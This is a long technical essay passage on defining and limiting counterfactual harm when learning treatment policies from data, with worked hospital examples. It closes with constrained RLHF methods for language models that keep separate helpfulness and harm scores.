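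s² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome under the drug and standard care, and ρ is the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. A trial provides every quantity in the formula except ρ. If m is 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 36% when ρ is 0, 24% when ρ is 0.75 and 0% when ρ is 1. The formula also assumes that the outcomes follow bell curves, which a Gaussian copula doesn't guarantee because it can join distributions of any shape.

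Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ to see how much the conclusions change. They tried 0, 0.5 and 1 with data on 8,916 simulated HIV patients. For a policy learned without regard to harm, they report a harm rate of 26.8% at all three values, although according to the formula it should have changed. These figures therefore don't show how much that policy's harm rate depends on ρ. Perhaps the researchers varied ρ when learning policies but not when measuring harm.

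Their paper covers only a single outcome. The extension to vectors below is not in it, but it follows from the standard rules for normal distributions. Let Σ₁ and Σ₀ be the covariance matrices of the outcome vector under the drug and standard care. These are tables of how much each component varies and how the components vary together. Let C be the table of covariances between a patient's components under the drug and the same patient's components under standard care, and let Cᵀ be C with its rows and columns exchanged. The covariance matrix of a patient's changes is then

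V = Σ₁ + Σ₀ − C − Cᵀ

With m for the vector of average changes and w for the weights,

Net harm rate = Φ(−wᵀm / √(wᵀVw))

The numerator is the average net change, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that change. A large trial gives good estimates of m, Σ₁ and Σ₀, but no trial can determine C.

The next table uses two equally weighted components. Each has an average gain of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 under either treatment, and the two are independent within each arm. The rows differ only in the entries of C.

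| Correlation between the two treatments | Net harm | Any-component harm | Harm on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 31% | 59% | 13% |
| 0.75 for the same component, 0 for different ones | 16% | 42% | 6% |
| 0 for the same component, 0.5 for different ones | 24% | 66% | 6% |

In the first row, the change in each component has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The net change has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, so the net harm rate is Φ(−1/2), or 31%. Each component falls for 36% of patients. The changes are independent, so both components fall for 13% of patients, and at least one falls for 36 + 36 − 13 = 59%. In the second row, patients who do well under one treatment tend to do well on the same component under the other, so their changes are smaller and all three rates are lower.

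The third row describes patients whose efficacy on the drug tends to be high when their well-being on standard care would have been high, and vice versa, so a gain in one component tends to come with a loss in the other. Compared with the first row, fewer patients are worse off overall but more are worse off in some respect. A trial would produce the same data in all three cases.

For net harm with fixed weights, the only unknown that matters is the correlation between a patient's weighted totals under the two treatments, so a hospital can vary that one number, as Li and colleagues suggest. For any-component harm, or for a range of weights, the hospital has to consider all of C, which has four entries with two components and nine with three.

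In this example, trying every correlation between the two totals from −1 to 1 gives net harm rates from 0% to 36%. This range misses the worst case, because the Makarov bounds, which allow any kind of dependence, go up to 72%. Sawant and Stensrud object in *Counterfactual Harm* that narrowing such bounds requires strong cross-world assumptions that cannot be tested even in principle. A hospital that uses a copula should at least report the wider range beside its preferred figure.

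### Which penalties data can evaluate

A hospital that only wants to rank policies may not need the harm rate. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) work out when the ranking is possible. A *loss* is a score for how bad a decision was. A standard loss depends only on the outcome of the chosen action, while a counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under the other actions.

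We could penalize giving a patient the drug in two ways. The first penalty applies whenever the patient would have recovered without the drug. The second applies only if that patient also does not recover with it. The first penalty depends on one potential outcome, so we can estimate how often it applies from the standard-care arm alone. With the recovery rates above, it would apply to 60% of patients if everyone took the drug. The second penalty depends on two potential outcomes of the same patient, and could apply to anywhere from 0% to 30% of patients before we take severity into account.

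Koch and Imai call a loss *additive* if we can write it as

loss = g(all potential outcomes) + Σₖ fₖ(chosen action, outcome under action k)

Each term fₖ uses the outcome under only one action. The term g can combine outcomes under different actions in any way, but it doesn't depend on the chosen action, so it cancels when we compare two policies. The data identify the difference in average loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. To identify the average loss itself for every policy, we must also be able to write the loss without g. These results assume that treatment in the data was as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and that each such patient could have received any of the treatments.

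The rule that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one is not additive. It would be additive only if the two counted equally, and in that case maximising the survival rate would already be enough.

Under an additive loss, considering counterfactuals can make a difference only when there are three or more actions. With two, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some standard loss. In one of Koch and Imai's examples, a judge can release an arrested person, release them under supervision or detain them. An additive loss can include a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, because that penalty depends on only one potential outcome. It can't include an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on the outcomes under both release and supervision.

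Koch and Imai also show that with binary outcomes, every counterfactual loss becomes additive under a monotonicity restriction. In a drug study, this restriction is usually the assumption that the drug never turns a recovery into a failure. That assumption sets the harm rate to zero, so it is little help to a hospital that wants to know whether the drug does harm.

The theorem extends to vectors because it allows any finite list of possible outcomes, and each item on the list can be a whole outcome vector. Three components scored from 0 to 10 give 11³ = 1,331 items. An additive loss can combine the components under one action in any way, such as adding a penalty when efficacy and well-being are both low. It can't make the penalty for one vector depend on which vector the same patient would have had under another action. Researchers can therefore use the data to evaluate any utility function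 applied to each vector separately, including ones that are correlation averse. They generally can't evaluate penalties for net harm, any-component harm or dominance harm, because all three compare one patient's vectors under two actions. Before collecting data, researchers can use a program from Koch and Imai to check whether a loss is additive. With 1,331 possible vectors, though, a real trial would have few patients for each one, so estimating even an additive loss would need some simplification.

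### Limiting harm without knowing the harm rate

A hospital can still keep harm below a limit if it treats everyone who *might* be harmed as a possible case of harm. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, turn this idea into a procedure. It covers one treatment, one baseline and a binary outcome. In its basic form it works roughly as follows:

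1. Use part of the data from a randomised trial to predict each patient's chance of a good outcome with and without the treatment.
2. Rank patients by their predicted gain divided by the highest harm rate that Kallus's bounds allow for patients like them.
3. In the rest of the data, flag treated patients who had a bad outcome and untreated patients who had a good one. The treatment can't harm anyone else. For each kind of patient, use only the arm in which the predictions imply fewer flags.
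4. Treat a new patient if the predicted gain is positive and few enough flagged patients rank at least as high.

If step 3 uses 399 patients and the limit is 2.5%, the procedure allows at most nine flagged patients at or above the new patient's rank, because (1 + 9)/(1 + 399) = 2.5%.

Jin and Egami prove that the chance of treating and harming a new patient is then at most 2.5%. Poor predictions in step 1 make the policy less beneficial but don't raise this limit. The proof requires that the new patient come from the same population as the trial, that patients not affect each other's outcomes, and that researchers know each patient's probability of treatment in the trial. Without randomisation, the guarantee holds only approximately in large samples. It also requires that the recorded characteristics account for who received treatment, and that researchers correctly model either the chance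 of treatment or the outcomes.

The limit applies to the number of patients harmed as a share of all patients, including those who go untreated. A policy that treated only 5% of patients could harm half of those it treated and still meet a limit of 2.5%. Patients who care about their own risk once they are offered the treatment would probably want a different guarantee.

Jin and Egami ran simulations with a 10% limit on the harm rate and the worst possible cross-world dependence. Their procedure kept the harm rate close to the limit, while three other methods far exceeded it. One of those methods assumes that a patient's two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated, which was false in these simulations. Another maximises the average outcome without any limit on harm.

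Jin and Egami also applied the procedure to an experiment in which people talked with ChatGPT about a conspiracy theory they believed. In the treatment group, the chatbot tried to talk them out of it, and in the control group the conversation was neutral. They counted the outcome as good if a person's belief score ended below 50. Among the 667 people set aside for testing, 27.4% of the treatment group and 10.0% of the control group had a good outcome.

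Based on those two rates alone, the persuasive conversation could have harmed up to 10% of people, meaning they would have ended below 50 after the neutral one. Using people's recorded characteristics lowered the estimated maximum to 3.9%. With a limit of 2.5%, the procedure selected 605 of the 667 people for the persuasive conversation.

| Policy | People treated | Estimated upper limit on harm | Estimated share with a good outcome |
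|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal policy | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

Leaving out 62 people therefore reduced good outcomes by two percentage points and lowered the limit on harm by 1.4 points. The standard errors on the two nonzero harm estimates are about one point, so how much the limit fell is uncertain. Who counts as harmed also depends on the cutoff. Someone whose belief rose from 60 to 90 because of the conversation would not count as harmed, but someone who ended at 51 instead of 49 would.

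Jin and Egami don't consider outcome vectors, but their method suggests two ways to limit any-component harm when each component is binary. The first is to change the flags to cover every treated patient with at least one bad component and every untreated patient with at least one good component. The guarantee should still hold, because everyone the treatment harms would be flagged in either arm. But many more patients would be flagged, so the policy would treat fewer people. If each of three independent components is good for 80% of treated patients, 49% of them would be flagged, compared with 20% for a single component.

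The second approach is to run the procedure once for each component and treat only patients who pass every time. With three components and a limit of 1% on each, at most 3% of patients would be treated and end up worse off on at least one. A hospital could also set a stricter limit for survival than for savings.

The procedure is harder to apply to net harm, because a weighted sum usually takes many values. Unless a treated patient has the highest possible total, their result alone can't rule out a higher total under standard care. The hospital could count harm only when treatment lowers a patient's total below a chosen cutoff, but it would miss large losses that don't cross the cutoff. Otherwise, it would need a new version of the procedure based on the Makarov bounds.

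### Harm by different routes

Even a harm rate of zero for a single outcome can hide harm if a treatment affects that outcome in more than one way. *Path-specific harm decomposition* separates harm that passes through an intermediate variable, called a *mediator*, from harm that doesn't. If a drug is toxic, toxicity can be the mediator and overall health the outcome. The paper compares three situations for each patient:

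- A: standard care, with the toxicity the patient would have on standard care
- B: the drug, with toxicity held at the level the patient would have on standard care
- C: the drug, with the toxicity it causes

Direct harm means that health is worse in B than in A, indirect harm that it is worse in C than in B, and total harm that it is worse in C than in A. Suppose health is either 1 or 0. From A to B to C, it goes from 1 to 0 to 1 for half of patients and from 0 to 1 to 0 for the other half. The total harm rate is zero, but the direct and indirect harm rates are both 50%. If a drugmaker removed the toxicity, all patients would be in situation B, where the first half have a health score of 0, although the original drug harmed nobody overall.

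No trial puts patients in situation B, so the method has to estimate how health would be distributed there. This requires the recorded characteristics to account for every common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Randomising the drug does not guarantee this, because it doesn't randomise toxicity. The method then applies Makarov bounds within groups of patients who have the same characteristics and averages the results.

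The paper tests this in a simulation where the true answers are known. The last column gives the tightest bounds possible if the separate distributions were known exactly.

| Route | Average effect | True harm rate | Tightest bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +1.15 | 41% | 22% to 45% |
| Indirect | +0.07 | 22% | 18% to 80% |
| Total | +1.22 | 22% | 8% to 33% |

The treatment directly harms 41% of people, even though its average direct effect is clearly positive. The bounds show that this rate must be at least 22%. Estimates from samples of 5,000 people gave somewhat wider ranges. The paper's method also corrects for errors in the estimated distributions. In the simplest set of simulations, its ranges for total harm, widened to allow for sampling error, contained the tightest bounds every time, while ranges from a simpler method did so 7% of the time.

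The same method was applied to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered low-income families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The mediator was neighbourhood poverty and the outcome was adults' psychological distress. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. The new analysis estimates that the voucher offer directly harmed at least 27% of participants, meaning the harm did not occur through a change in neighbourhood poverty. The bounds on indirect harm were too wide to be of much use.

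The 27% figure counts any rise in distress, however small. It does not mean that the vouchers left 27% of adults worse off overall, since living in a less poor neighbourhood may have made up for the direct harm. The figure could also be wrong if something unrecorded, such as losing a job after the experiment began, affected both where people lived and how distressed they were.

Applying this to outcome vectors would show, for example, whether a drug harms well-being directly and efficacy through missed doses. For net harm with fixed weights, researchers could use the weighted sum as the outcome and leave the rest of the method unchanged. For any-component harm, they would need the joint distribution of all components in each of the three situations, so the assumption about common causes would have to hold for every component. The search for the largest gap would also have to cover every target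 instead of every threshold on one scale, and the number of targets grows very quickly with the number of components.

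## Learning one policy with weights, penalties and limits

Once a hospital has defined harm and decided how to estimate it, it still has to find a policy, using either a penalty for harm or a limit on it.

### Subtracting estimated harm

Li and colleagues use a penalty. Their method suits treatments that doctors can change over time, such as HIV drugs that they review every month. Its first stage rewrites the data:

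1. For patients in each state, predict the average outcome of each action and how much outcomes vary. A patient's state is everything recorded about them at that time, such as recent test results.
2. Use these predictions and an assumed correlation to estimate each action's harm rate compared with the baseline action.
3. Replace every recorded outcome with the outcome minus β times the estimated harm rate, where β sets the size of the penalty.

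If a patient had an outcome of 6 on a drug with an estimated harm rate of 20%, and β is 5, the new outcome is 6 − 5 × 0.2 = 5.

The second stage is *fitted Q-iteration*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. It estimates Q(x, a), the total future score of a patient who is in state x, receives action a now and receives the best available actions afterwards. Later months count for less, and in the experiments each month counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The software starts with Q = 0 everywhere and computes a target for each record:

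target = new outcome + 0.9 × (highest Q in the patient's next state)

With a new outcome of 5 and a best next value of 20, the target is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23. The software then fits a model to predict the targets from states and actions, uses the model to compute better targets, and repeats. The final policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state. Only the data have changed, so a hospital could replace fitted Q-iteration with another learning algorithm.

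The method checks for harm one month at a time by comparing each month's outcome with what the baseline would have given the same patient in the same state. A drug is therefore penalized in the first month if it makes someone feel worse for that month, even if they feel better for the next two years. There is no penalty for a drug that feels fine now but leaves the patient in a worse state later, although Q includes the poorer outcomes that follow.

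Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned policy comes close to the best policy under the same penalty, in total score and in harm. But their bound multiplies any error in the estimated harm rates by 1/(1 − 0.9)² = 100, and by other factors. The proof also requires those estimates to approach the true harm rates as the data grow, which won't happen if the assumed correlation is wrong. And it doesn't guarantee that harm will stay below a level the hospital chose in advance.

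The size of β strongly affects both harm and the outcome. In one simulation, a β of 0.1 cut the average size of harm from 0.126 to 0.070, while the outcome fell only from 2.304 to 2.264. A β of 0.5 reduced harm to 0.043 and the outcome to 1.712. Raising β to 0.9 did not reduce harm further but cut the outcome to 0.981, below the 1.548 from choosing actions at random.

### The HIV test

The main test used the simulated HIV patients mentioned earlier, with 60 months of records for each. Li and colleagues grouped the drugs into four combinations and made one of them the baseline. These are their estimates when they assumed a correlation of 0:

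| Policy | Outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore harm | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Penalty, β = 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| Penalty, β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |
| Choose at random | 3.360 | 33.9% |
| Historical frequencies | 3.345 | 38.3% |

With β at 5, the harm rate falls by about 70% and the outcome by about 16%. The harm rate falls less with an assumed correlation of 0.5 (59%) or 1 (58%).

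Li and colleagues conclude that the historical treatment strategies leave much room for improvement. But the policy in the last row picks each combination as often as it appears in the records, without looking at the patient. Doctors match drugs to patients, so they may have done considerably better than this policy.

The harm rates are also less certain than they look, because Li and colleagues scored the policies with the same kind of harm model they used for training. If the model underestimates the harm of some drug, the policy will prescribe that drug too often and the evaluation will underestimate the resulting harm. The evaluation reweights the records to reflect the drugs the policy would choose in a given month, but it doesn't adjust for how the policy's earlier choices would have changed the patient's state by then.

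The table can also be used to check how the learned policy trades outcome against harm. With β at 5, the policy should maximise the outcome minus five times the harm rate. This penalised score is 5.112 − 0.405 = 4.71 for the penalised policy and 6.063 − 1.340 = 4.72 for the policy that ignores harm. With β at 3, the scores are 4.96 and 5.26 respectively. The policy that ignores harm scores higher in five of the nine combinations of penalty and correlation that Li and colleagues tried. The method maximises a discounted total, which the table doesn't include, so the two measures need not agree exactly. Still, the gap at β = 3 suggests that the learned policy gave up more outcome than was justified by the penalty.

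### One penalty for each component

With an outcome vector, the hospital could set a separate penalty for each component. Li and colleagues don't write out such a version, but it would look like this:

score = Σₖ wₖYₖ(a) − Σₖ βₖHRₖ(x; a, a′)

Here wₖ is the weight on component k, and HRₖ is the share of patients in state x who would do worse on that component under action a than under the baseline a′. Both stages of the algorithm could then run as before, with one harm model per component.

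The formula does not determine how large the penalty on a loss should be. Suppose an insurer pays for the new drug in the original example, so that only efficacy and well-being count, each with a weight of 1, and a blood test reveals each patient's type. Type 2 patients gain three points of efficacy and are certain to lose two points of well-being, so treating them scores 3 − 2 − β, where β is the penalty on well-being. The hospital treats them if β is below 1. The weighted sum lets the gain in efficacy offset the loss of well-being, and the penalty partly reverses this.

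Without the blood test, the hospital has to make one decision for everybody. The average gain is 2.25 points, and each component gets worse for a quarter of patients. If both penalties are 2, the score is 2.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.25, so everyone gets the drug. With the test and the same penalties, the hospital would withhold the drug from types 2 and 3.

The swapped version of the drug, in which type 3 patients bear both losses, also scores 1.25, because adding up component harm rates counts losses regardless of whether they fall on the same people. If the hospital cares about this overlap, it could penalise net harm by running the original algorithm on the weighted total, or it could penalise any-component harm, which requires more assumptions about cross-world dependence.

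### Limiting a side effect

Doctors may find it easier to set a maximum for a side effect than to say how many outcome points a rise of ten percentage points in the harm rate is worth. In 2018, Wang, Fu and Zeng took this approach to insulin treatment for type 2 diabetes. Their benefit-risk method, BR-O, searches for the treatment rule with the greatest average benefit among rules whose average risk stays below a threshold. They designed it for randomised trials, where researchers know each patient's chance of receiving each treatment.

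*Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary medical records. Its method, PLUC, handles one treatment, a main outcome between 0 and 1, and an adverse event that either happens or doesn't. The policy may raise the rate of the adverse event by at most a chosen amount α above what it would be if nobody were treated. If 25% of patients would have the event without treatment and α is 0.1, at most 35% may have it under the policy.

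For patients with characteristics x, let benefit(x) be the treatment's average effect on the main outcome and risk(x) its average effect on the probability of the adverse event. PLUC gives each patient a score ψ(x) between −1 and 1, and the probability of treatment, π(x), rises with the score. Apart from a constant, PLUC chooses the scores that minimise

E[(ψ(x) − benefit(x))²] + λ × (E[π(x) × risk(x)] − α)

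The first part moves each score towards the patient's expected benefit. The second lowers the scores of patients at risk, and lowers them more when λ is larger. This kind of expression is called a *Lagrangian*, which is an objective plus a multiple of the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit.

In the simplest setting, π(x) = (1 + ψ(x))/2. If the score can take any form and stays between −1 and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

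ψ(x) = benefit(x) − (λ/4) × risk(x)

For a patient with an expected benefit of 0.4 and an added risk of 0.2, the score is 0.4 and the probability of treatment is 70% when λ = 0. With λ = 4, the score falls to 0.2 and the probability to 60%, and with λ = 10, they fall to −0.1 and 45%. So the limit still involves an exchange rate between benefit and risk, but the hospital doesn't have to choose it.

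PLUC finds the scores with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from the 1950s:

1. Give every patient a score of −1, which means treating nobody.
2. Work out, for each patient, whether a higher or lower score would reduce the Lagrangian, and how strongly.
3. Find the S-shaped function of patients' characteristics that best follows those directions.
4. Replace the scores with a weighted average of the old scores and the new function, then return to step 2.

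The new function has full weight in the first round, two thirds in the second and half in the third. An average of numbers between −1 and 1 stays in that range, so the algorithm never has to correct an out-of-range score. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the upper bound on the error. The experiments used 40 rounds.

The estimates of benefit and risk can bias the Lagrangian even if they predict outcomes well. PLUC therefore alternates between adjusting those estimates and running Frank-Wolfe again. It uses one third of the data for the initial estimates, another third to learn policies, and the rest to choose among them. In the experiments it had 50 candidate policies, which differed in λ and in how sharply the probability of treatment rises with the score. A candidate passes if the upper 95% confidence bound on its added risk is within the limit. If none passes, PLUC recommends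 treating nobody. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues do not correct for testing 50 policies, so the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes could be above 5%.

### What PLUC assumes and how well it works

PLUC assumes that treatment never lowers the average risk of the adverse event among patients with the same characteristics. The assumption fails for events that a drug causes in some groups and prevents in others, as might happen with hospital admissions.

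A stronger version of the assumption is that treatment never prevents the adverse event in any individual. The limit on the average then also limits the harm rate for that event, because no prevented events can offset the ones treatment causes. With α at 0.1, at most 10% of all patients would have an event because of the policy. The simulations satisfy this stronger version, but doctors could rarely verify it. PLUC also sets no limit on how many patients do worse on the main outcome.

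Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested PLUC on simulated samples of 3,000, 6,000 and 18,000 patients, with 50 repeats of each. In the main simulation, treating everyone would raise the rate of adverse events by 37.5 percentage points. Treating only those whose main outcome would improve would raise it by about 13 points, still above the limit of 10. As the samples grew, PLUC's policies approached those of an ideal version that used the true effects. A simpler version that didn't adjust its estimates performed almost as well as PLUC, and about equally well once the researchers turned probabilities into yes-or-no recommendations.

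The researchers could run BR-O only on the smallest samples, and it failed to find a solution in 33 of 50 runs. When it succeeded, it sometimes achieved better outcomes than PLUC but broke the limit. In another simulation, where the treatment had so little effect on adverse events that the limit hardly mattered, BR-O always found a solution and did better than PLUC. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BR-O, since the researchers had to adapt it to a setting it wasn't designed for. The simulations also don't show how PLUC would perform on real medical records.

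A stricter rule would treat only patients who benefit and whose own added risk is at most 10 percentage points. In the main simulation, about half of patients would benefit, but only about 3% would qualify under this rule. A limit on average added risk can allow many more people to be treated because patients with low added risk offset those with high added risk.

### Limits over a course of treatment

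When treatment continues for months, a limit has to cover many decisions. The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which the patient's next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗYₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₖ,ₜ] ≤ bₖ for every k

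Here γ is the discount factor, cₖ,ₜ is cost k at time t, and bₖ is its limit. A hospital could use efficacy as the outcome and treat money spent and losses of well-being as costs. It then has to choose a limit for each cost instead of weighting the costs against efficacy.

In these totals, a good month can make up for a bad one, in the same patient or in someone else. Discounting also gives late harm little weight. If γ is 0.9 per month, a side effect two years from now counts about 8% (0.9²⁴) as much as the same side effect today. Discounting this steep is hard to justify for a disability, though it may be reasonable for money.

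The limits can also come from a baseline policy. In 2021, Satija and colleagues studied how to use records from a known baseline policy to improve on it for several objectives. Users can weight the objectives, but the new policy must, with high probability, do at least as well as the baseline on each one. Where the records contain too few examples of an action in some state, the method keeps the baseline's probability of choosing that action. They tested it on a simulated grid world and on records of patients with sepsis.

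This requirement is stricter than requiring a weighted sum to improve. If savings are one of the objectives, it can rule out every use of the new drug, because each treated patient costs one point more. But it applies only to averages, so a policy can meet it while some patients do worse.

### How an average limit allows harm

Suppose again that the insurer pays and that a blood test reveals each patient's type. The hospital wants to maximise average efficacy without letting average well-being fall below its level under standard care. The table shows three policies.

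| Who gets the drug | Average efficacy | Average well-being | Types harmed on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +2 | +0.25 | 2 and 3 |
| Types 1, 2 and 4 | +2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Types 1 and 4 | +1.75 | +0.5 | none |

The hospital will choose the second policy. Types 1 and 4 gain one point of well-being each and type 2 loses two, so the average doesn't change. The policy does at least as well as standard care on both objectives, yet it harms the well-being of a quarter of patients. Treating only types 1 and 4 would harm nobody on either component, but it would lower average efficacy by 0.75 points.

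Setting limits for each type would solve the problem here because all patients of the same type respond in the same way, but real groups are more mixed. If the hospital's records didn't distinguish type 2 from type 4, the combined group would lose half a point of well-being on average. A limit for that group would then deny the drug to type 4 patients, who gain on both components. If they didn't distinguish types 1, 2 and 4, the average would be zero again and the limit would not prevent the harm to type 2.

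### When a penalty and a limit agree

A penalty and a limit often lead to the same policy. Suppose the hospital maximises average efficacy minus β times the share of patients harmed on either component. Giving the drug to type 2 as well as types 1 and 4 adds 0.75 points of efficacy and 25 percentage points of harm, so the hospital will treat type 2 if β is below 3 and refuse if it is above 3. It will also treat type 2 if the harm rate is limited to 25%, and refuse if the limit is 0%.

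In general, the policy with the highest penalised score is also the best policy under a limit set at its own harm rate, because any policy that caused no more harm and had a better outcome would have a higher penalised score. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for their method.

The reverse doesn't always hold. With a limit of 10%, the hospital can treat types 1 and 4 plus 40% of type 2 patients, chosen by lottery, for an average efficacy of 1.75 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 2.05. No penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. At β = 3 it ties with every other lottery, and at any other value the hospital treats either all type 2 patients or none.

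Without lotteries, a penalty can miss a policy completely. Imagine that a hospital must adopt one of three written guidelines:

| Guideline | Average efficacy | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.75 | 0% |
| Middle | 2.0 | 12% |
| Bold | 2.5 | 25% |

With a limit of 15%, the middle guideline is best. But no penalty can select it, because it beats the cautious guideline on penalised score only if β is below about 2.1, and the bold one only if β is above about 3.8. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for fair decisions in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*. They warn that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when the set of available policies is not convex, meaning that it lacks some mixtures of its members. They add that such sets are typical of many ways of writing policies in software.

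Penalties and limits also behave differently when the population changes. If type 2 patients become half of all patients and β is 2, the hospital will still treat all of them, and the harm rate will rise from 25% to 50%. With a limit of 10%, the hospital will treat only 20% of type 2 patients, down from 40%. The limit controls total harm, but it makes a patient's chance of treatment depend on how many similar patients there are.

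### Language models with separate scores for help and harm

Developers have applied the same methods to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score causes problems when the most helpful response is also the most dangerous, as when someone asks how to commit a crime.

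*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits the score into one for helpfulness and one for harm. Annotators checked each response for 14 kinds of harm, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model learned a helpfulness score from these rankings, and another learned a cost, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

Ideally, Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. They considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning because a model can give so many different responses. They therefore limited the average cost, and trained the model to maximise

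average helpfulness − λ × (average cost + d)

A positive d makes the limit stricter. During training, λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the developers don't have to decide in advance how much helpfulness to give up for less harm. They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful.

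A limit on average cost has the same weakness as the hospital's limit on average well-being. A very cautious response to one prompt can offset a dangerous response to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the response to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

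To fix this, they replace each cost C with max(0, C) before averaging. The two responses then have costs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. The average can be zero only if every response is safe. The formula max(0, C) has the same form as the harm value, except that its baseline is a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe instead of the result of another action. Training rewards every response for helpfulness and penalizes only the unsafe ones for their cost.

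Peng and colleagues tried both kinds of limit on a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make the model safer, but training with the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses. Peng and colleagues claim safety only for nearly all prompts, because checking every possible response during training is impractical.

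Later methods have moved only partway from average limits to limits on each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high probability, but the limit still applies to the average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also limits the average and gives much the same reason as Dai and colleagues. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still uses an average limit in a test on a language model with 70 million parameters.

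*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits the whole distribution of costs, because an average can hide rare catastrophes. It requires stochastic dominance over a reference model, which rules out accepting a few terrible responses in exchange for making many others slightly safer. But a comparison that pools all prompts can still miss harm on individual ones. Suppose the reference model's costs on two prompts are −10 and 5, and the new model's are 5 and −10. The two distributions are identical, yet the response to the first prompt is 15 points worse.

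Developers can detect this kind of change more easily than a hospital can, because they can run both models on the same prompt and score both responses. In the two-prompt example, with the reference model as the baseline, the harm rate is 50% and the harm value is 15/2 = 7.5. Because responses vary by chance, developers have to decide whether to compare single responses or each model's average on a prompt, much as Gelman and Mikhaeil had to decide whether to average over the spin of a revolver. These scores describe only the responses, and a user who acts on one model's advice will never learn what would have happened with the other's.

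## Learning a set of policies with different trade-offs

A hospital can learn many policies with different trade-offs and choose between them once it has seen their results. If it learns only one, it has to set its weights, penalties or limits before it knows how they will affect patients. It might impose a strict limit on lost well-being and find out too late that a slightly looser one would have helped many more patients. A set of policies also helps when people disagree about the weights or change their minds, because a new committee can pick another policy from the same set.

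The set should include only *Pareto-optimal* policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The objectives are usually averages over all patients, such as average efficacy.

### Six rules and a lottery

Suppose a blood test reveals each patient's type before treatment with the new drug. A fixed rule treats either all patients of a type or none of them, so with four types there are 2⁴ = 16 fixed rules. Only six of the 16 are Pareto-optimal. The table gives their average results compared with treating nobody.

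| Who gets the drug | Efficacy | Savings | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 1 | +1 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Types 1 and 4 | +1.75 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Types 1, 3 and 4 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Types 1, 2 and 4 | +2.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Everyone | +2 | −1 | +0.25 |

The other ten rules are eliminated. For example, treating only type 4 costs the same as treating only type 1 and has the same effect on well-being, but it adds less efficacy.

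Treating everyone is on the list only because the rules are fixed. The one other rule with at least as much efficacy, treating types 1, 2 and 4, does worse on well-being. But the hospital could treat types 1 and 4, hold a lottery that gives the drug to half of type 2, and never treat type 3. The averages would then be (+2.125, −0.625, +0.25), which is better than treating everyone on efficacy and savings and equal on well-being.

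Treating everyone isn't the best policy under any positive weights, either. A weighted sum is highest when the hospital treats exactly those types whose net change is positive. Let the weight on efficacy be 1, the weight on savings s, and the weight on well-being v. The net change for type 2 patients is 3 − s − 2v, which, since s is positive, can be above zero only if v is below 1.5. For type 3 patients it is −2 − s + v, which can be above zero only if v is above 2, so no value of v meets both conditions.

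### Is the lottery acceptable?

The lottery is hard to justify to a type 2 patient. Lotteries are often used to give everyone an equal chance at a scarce drug, but this drug isn't scarce, and the only reason for the lottery is that it improves the averages. She may miss out on the drug even if it is good for her on balance, or have to take it even if it is bad for her. A fixed rule would serve her better unless she finds the two options about equally good.

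The hospital can often get the same averages by asking patients which treatment they prefer instead of using a lottery. If half of type 2 patients value efficacy enough to want the drug and the other half refuse it, the result is again (+2.125, −0.625, +0.25), and every type 2 patient gets the treatment they prefer. A lottery is easier to defend when doctors don't know which treatment is better, because it then also produces evidence. But that makes it an experiment, so patients should be able to decline.

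A fixed rule can also imitate a lottery. Treating only the type 2 patients born on even-numbered dates would give nearly the same averages. This rule isn't random, but a patient could make the same complaint about it, because date of birth has nothing to do with who benefits.

### Sweeping the weights

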